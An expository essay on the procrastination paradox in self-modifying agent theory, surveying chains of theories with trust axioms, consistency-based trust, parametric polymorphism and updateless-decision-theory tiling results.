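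Suppose that B_i returns 1 with probability below 1. Then so does B_(i+1), because B_i is at least as likely to return 1. The i-th agent must therefore press, which means that B_i returns 1 with probability 1, a contradiction. So every B_i returns 1 with probability 1, and each agent is then free to press or not. The rules therefore allow a case in which no agent ever presses, even though the oracle reports that one certainly will. This result is slightly weaker than the one for the chain of theories, where every agent has to defer, because here the agents can procrastinate but don't have to.

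The oracle can make the same mistake about a simpler machine, which checks the agents in turn and returns 1 as soon as it finds one that presses the button. If none does, the machine runs forever. The definition in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* requires the oracle to treat a machine that may not halt as if it returned 1 with some definite probability. That probability must be at least the chance that the machine really returns 1, and at most one minus the chance that it returns 0. For a machine that never halts, any value from 0 to 1 meets this requirement, so the oracle may treat the search as if it returned 1 even though no agent presses the button.

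### Does it matter if time is finite?

Several readers have doubted that the problem is worth solving, because real agents don't have infinitely many successors and many decision problems become strange when an agent can wait as long as it likes. Those who think the paradox matters reply that a person sees at once that somebody has to press the button, even in the infinite case, so a formal account of reasoning that misses this is incomplete.

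In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a post about the tiling paper, Yudkowsky uses a comparison to chess to answer the general complaint that real agents are always bounded. He argues that someone who could not describe a perfect chess player even with unlimited computing power would have little hope of building one that runs on a real machine. He admits that self-modifying agents may not be analogous, but thinks research has to start somewhere.

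The comparison is less convincing for the button than for chess, because limited computing power makes chess harder, while a deadline removes the button problem. If the goal is for some agent to press the button before step 1,000, and the agents search for proofs within a time limit, a finite computation can check whether they succeed. A consistent theory that contains PA cannot prove a false statement of this kind. The agents may wait until the last permitted step, but the agent at that step presses the button because it has no successor to defer to.

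Still, a designer who relies on a deadline has to supply one, and the endless chain was meant to avoid fixing a limit in advance. One agent's decision can also be enough to lose the goal. Suppose that A_0 can build a machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF and presses the button when it finds one. On the guarded chain, T_0 proves that ZF is inconsistent, so it proves that this machine will press the button. A_0 could build it and regard the job as done. If ZF is consistent, the machine searches forever and never presses the button.

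Another objection is that the agents make a mistake in reasoning. Their argument resembles a recursive program with no base case, because each agent's success depends on the next agent's, without end. If the relation between agents and successors were well-founded, so that every line of successors had to end, some agent would press the button.

This explains why the conclusion is false, but it doesn't identify an invalid step, because every step of A_n's proof follows from the axioms of T_n. The agent never needs a base case, because the trust axiom lets it infer "someone will press" directly from "T_(n+1) proves that someone will press". The axioms are wrong, so checking the proof more carefully would not help. Requiring every line of successors to end would repair the axioms but bring back the finite stack.

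### An agent that does press the button

Suppose every agent instead uses plain ZFC, with no trust axioms. A ZFC proof that some later agent presses the button would also prove that some statement is unprovable in ZFC, and therefore that ZFC is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, no such proof exists. So the first agent finds no reason to wait and presses the button immediately.

Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox". The agent finishes the job because it cannot trust a successor that reasons as it does. For the same reason, it cannot use the general argument to approve such a successor for a job that only a successor could finish.

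## How much can agents trust their successors and still get the task done?

Agents on the guarded chain never press the button, and the ZFC agent cannot approve a successor like itself. Agents that partially trust their successors might do better than either, if their theories are sound.

Soundness is enough to rule out endless delay. An agent leaves the button alone only after proving that a later agent will press it, and if its theory is sound, a later agent does press it. Agents with sound theories can therefore put the job off for a while, but not forever. Since full trust makes every theory in a chain unsound, the question is how much the theories can trust their successors while remaining sound.

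### Trusting the next theory to be consistent

Fallenstein worked out one such chain with Paul Christiano at the December 2013 workshop. Each T_n is PA plus a single axiom:

if ψ(n), then T_(n+1) is consistent.

The guard ψ(n) is the same as Herreshoff's, but with ZFC in place of ZF. PA again proves it for each particular n, so T_n proves that T_(n+1) is consistent. Hilton's argument again shows that all the theories are consistent if ZFC is. They are then also sound, because the only axiom T_n adds to PA is true if T_(n+1) is consistent. Consistency is not enough to make Herreshoff's trust axioms true, because they are true only if everything T_(n+1) proves is true, and a consistent theory can prove falsehoods.

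Fallenstein's axiom gives T_n trust in all Π1 statements, for the following reason:

1. Suppose T_(n+1) proves a false Π1 statement, "for all k, P(k)".
2. Then P(k) fails for some number k. A computation shows this, so PA proves that P(k) fails.
3. T_(n+1) contains PA, so it proves this too and is inconsistent.

PA can formalise these steps, and T_n proves that T_(n+1) is consistent. So T_n proves that every Π1 theorem of T_(n+1) is true.

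This is enough for a goal such as "the agents never destroy the world". If the world is computable, and only a bounded amount of computation can happen before any given time, a program can check whether the world still exists at time t. The goal that it exists at every t is then a Π1 statement. So is "action b leads to the goal", provided a program can check whether the agent performs b. An agent that uses T_n can therefore approve a successor that uses T_(n+1), and the line of successors can continue without limit.

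"Some agent presses the button" is a Σ1 statement if the agents search for proofs within a time limit. A consistent theory can prove a false Σ1 statement, as PA plus the claim that PA is inconsistent does. So A_n can no longer infer that someone will press the button just because T_(n+1) proves it. The same restriction blocks the argument by which Herreshoff's theories prove that their guard fails somewhere, since that claim is also Σ1.

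As on Herreshoff's chain, each theory is weaker than the one before it. But one common measure of a theory's strength is its proof-theoretic ordinal, which reflects how long an ordering the theory can prove to be well-founded, and by this measure the theories eventually stop getting weaker. The ordinal never increases along the chain, and it cannot decrease infinitely often, which is the same fact about ordinals that made the finite stack run out. Fallenstein conjectured, without checking, that every theory in the chain has the same ordinal as PA.

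### Turning utility into a Π1 goal

An agent that does nothing may satisfy the goal of never destroying the world. To get useful work out of the chain, Fallenstein and Soares express a comparison of utilities as a Π1 statement. The agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each time step t, and each step has a weight γ_t, where the weights have a finite sum. The expected utility at step t is u_t if the agent takes a proposed action and v_t if it takes its default action. The agent needs to prove that the weighted sum of the u_t is at least that of the v_t.

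Each sum has infinitely many terms, but the comparison is equivalent to the following statement. For all T and T′,

(sum of γ_t·u_t up to step T) + (sum of γ_t after step T) ≥ (sum of γ_t·v_t up to step T′).

The left side is the most the proposed action could still achieve given its first T steps, and the right side is the least the default could achieve given its first T′ steps. If the proposed action is worse, the inequality fails once T and T′ are large enough, and a finite computation can show this. So the statement is Π1, as long as the utilities, the weights, and the total of the weights are all computable rational numbers.

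For the button, this works like a soft deadline. Let the weights be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ..., and let the utility be 1 at the step when an agent first presses it and 0 at every other step. Pressing at once is worth 1/2. After two steps without a press, the remaining weights add up to only 1/4, which refutes the claim that waiting was as good as pressing at once. An endless line of agents that wait is worth 0, and no sound theory proves that it is worth more.

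The drawback is that the agents' goal changes. The original agents did not care when someone pressed the button, while these agents value a press at the tenth step at only 1/1024. A designer can choose weights that shrink more slowly, but as long as their sum is finite, the distant future has to count for less and less.

### Trusting a successor to press the button

Logicians had studied chains like Fallenstein's long before. Haim Gaifman asked whether a program could list a sequence of consistent theories, each proving the next one consistent. Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay independently showed that it could, and Łełyk and Walsh state the result for sound theories that extend PA. The other half of the theorem is that PA cannot prove, of any such sequence, that every theory in it proves the next one consistent, the same limit that made the plain chain fail.

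Stronger trust comes in levels. A theory is m-consistent if it is consistent with every true Π_m statement. This is equivalent to proving no false Σ_m statement, and to proving no false Π_(m+1) statement. Plain consistency is the case m = 0, which is why it gave trust in Π1 statements. At m = 1, the trust extends to Σ1 statements, such as "some agent presses the button". It also extends to Π2 statements, which have the form "for all n, for some k, P(n,k)", such as "after every step, some agent presses the button again".

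Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, constructed a chain that a program can list, in which every theory is 1-consistent and proves the next one 1-consistent. Their theories are not sound, because each has the false axiom that a certain fragment of PA proves a false Σ1 statement. This axiom does not make the theories prove false Σ1 statements, but a chain of sound theories would be better. Łełyk and Walsh later constructed one with PA as the base theory. T_n is PA plus "T_(n+1) is 1-consistent", provided a new guard holds at n. The guard holds at n if every Σ1 statement with an S-proof coded by a number up to n is true. Here S is a stronger sound theory that contains the statement that 1-consistency can be iterated over PA any finite number of times. Since S is sound, the guard always holds.

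An agent on this chain can trust its successor to press the button, so the procrastination paradox seems to return. Both papers are about logic rather than agents, but we can work out what time-limited agents would do. For each n, T_n proves "some agent after A_n presses the button", by the same six steps as before. If every agent found its proof, no agent would press, and T_n would have proved a false Σ1 statement. This cannot happen because T_n is 1-consistent, so some agents must fail to find the proof in time, and those agents press the button.

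They fail because the proof is no longer short. With Herreshoff's guard, A_n only has to check whether one number encodes a proof. With the new guard, it has to go through every Σ1 theorem that S proves by a proof coded up to n and find a number that makes the theorem true. These searches can become so long that no time limit PA can prove to be finite is enough for every agent. So an agent can defer while it has time to justify its trust, but eventually one runs out of time and does the job itself.

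### Where listable chains stop

Pakhomov and Walsh also proved that this is as far as a listable chain can go. No program can list a sequence of 2-consistent theories, each of which proves the next one 2-consistent. Their proof resembles the one that showed the plain chain to be inconsistent. Let C be the statement that such a sequence exists, and reason in a weak base theory with C as an extra axiom:

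1. Take such a sequence and remove T_0. In the shortened sequence, each theory still proves the next one 2-consistent. This is a true Π2 statement, since it says that for every n there is a certain proof.
2. T_0 is 2-consistent, so it is consistent with this statement.
3. T_0 also proves that T_1, the first theory of the shortened sequence, is 2-consistent. So T_0 is consistent with C.
4. T_0 contains the base theory, so the base theory plus C is consistent.

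The base theory plus C therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent. So C is false. Step 2 needs 2-consistency, because a theory that is only 1-consistent may be inconsistent with some true Π2 statement.

The button example gives another proof of Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem for theories that contain PA. This proof is inferred from the deferral argument and is not their own. In this version, the agents search for proofs without a time limit. If a program can list the chain, "T_k proves φ" is a Σ1 statement and, as before, "some agent after A_n presses the button" is Σ2. The deferral argument needs T_n to trust T_(n+1) only about Σ2 statements. If each theory proves the next one 2-consistent, that trust follows, so every agent defers and every T_n proves a false Σ2 statement, which means none of the theories is 2-consistent. *On the hierarchy of natural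 theories* (2021) states the theorem in this form, as a limit on theories that prove no false Σ2 statements.

A chain that no program can list might still escape the limit. Antonio Montalbán and Shavrukov independently asked what happens if the program may consult an oracle for the halting problem, which tells it whether any given program ever stops. Łełyk and Walsh found that the answer depends on how the theories refer to the chain:

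| How a formula describes the chain | A chain for 2-consistency exists | No such chain exists |
|---|---|---|
| It says which sentences are axioms of T_n | with a Π1 formula | with a Σ1 formula |
| It gives a program that lists the axioms of T_n | with a Π2 formula | with a Σ2 formula |

A halting oracle can decide Π1 statements, so the answer is yes for the first kind of description. The answer is no for the second kind, because every sequence of programs computable with this oracle has a Σ2 description. (In the second row, T_n has to prove that whichever program the formula picks out for T_(n+1) lists a 2-consistent theory. The negative result still holds if T_n has to prove this only about the actual program, provided T_n also proves that the formula picks out some program.) Similar results hold for every m above 2.

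These chains escape the button argument because the agents' behaviour is harder to describe. With a Π1 formula for the axioms, for instance, "some later agent presses the button" becomes a Σ3 statement, and 2-consistency does not justify trusting a successor's proofs of such statements. But the chains are of little use for building machines, because a designer could not write code that lets every agent work out its successor's theory. Each theory has a program that lists its axioms, yet no single program can find all these programs in order.

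### One theory with an unspecified number

All these chains give each agent a different theory. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe another of Fallenstein's ideas, parametric polymorphism, in which every agent uses the same one. The theory T_κ is PA with an extra symbol κ, which stands for a natural number that the axioms leave unspecified. For every formula φ(κ), it has the axiom

if κ > 0 and T_κ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

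An agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe for κ steps. Suppose it is considering a successor of the same design, which will take over after one step. The successor will do only what T_κ proves to be safe for κ steps. If κ > 0, the axiom lets the agent conclude that the successor's actions are safe for κ − 1 steps. The agent can check the first step itself, so it can conclude that the plan is safe for κ steps. If κ = 0, there are no steps to prove safe.

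T_κ is sound, meaning that its theorems are true whichever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the extra axioms hold trivially and the rest is PA. Now suppose that all theorems are true when κ is n. When κ is n + 1, the extra axioms say only that these theorems are true with n in place of κ, which we have just supposed. So the axioms are true for n + 1, and so are the theorems that follow from them. By induction, the theorems are true for every number. T_κ does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because it proves only that it is consistent if κ > 0, and it does not prove that κ > 0.

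A proof that an action is safe for κ steps therefore shows us that it is safe for any number of steps, even though the agent may be unable to prove this as a single statement. But the method works only for goals that make sense over κ steps for every value of κ. The goal "Some agent presses the button within κ steps" must hold even for the smallest values of κ, so an agent with this goal would have to press at once and could never leave the job to a successor. The goal "It is still possible to press the button after κ steps" is met even by agents that wait forever. The axiom also lowers κ by one each time it is used, even when no time passes, so an agent that consults another program about the present moment can turn the program's proof of φ(κ) only into φ(κ − 1).

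### Trust without proofs

More recent work on tiling replaces proof with expected utility. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They also define trust differently, saying that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when it has the chance. A design tiles if its earlier versions trust its later ones.

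Demski and colleagues study agents that follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before observing anything. Their main theorem covers UDT 1.0, a version that chooses the response to each observation separately. Under five assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The most demanding assumption about trust is "Faith in Joint Argmax". The agent need not know what its later self will choose, but it must expect that choice to be worth at least as much as the best one it could specify now. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They concede that the assumption comes close to requiring the agent to predict its successor, which a tiling result is meant to avoid.

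Another assumption is that each self-modification changes the response to one observation and cannot force a further self-modification. The formalism also excludes loops of self-modification that never settle on a definite behaviour. An agent in this setting therefore cannot postpone its task by rewriting itself forever, but it might still postpone it by waiting. The theorem shows only that the agent has no reason to change its code, and waiting another day with unchanged code is not a self-modification. If the agent is certain that it will press the button later, waiting and pressing now have the same expected utility and the decision rule allows either, so the theorem does not guarantee that the agent will ever press the button.

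The proof also relies on the agent having expectations about its own expectations. Demski and colleagues suggest that Christiano's probabilistic logic could make these rigorous. That logic has its own version of the procrastination paradox, so using it could bring back endless delay. For more realistic agents, they favour logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and improves them as it computes for longer.

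*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the faith assumption. If the agent's expectation about its later choice can be wrong by up to ε, its preference for modifying itself is also at most ε, because the rest of the argument does not magnify the error. The paper then considers an agent that repeatedly makes the same kind of decision and learns from the rewards. Under further conditions on its learning, its average preference for self-modification tends to zero. One version of the result avoids assumptions about how the agent's choices affect one another, but the agent must commit to trying every combination of actions infinitely often, on a shrinking share of rounds.

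Such an agent learns that waiting is a mistake if it earns a lower reward in the rounds when it waits. If the button has no deadline, the agent never gets this evidence, because a later press is still possible after any finite number of days without one.
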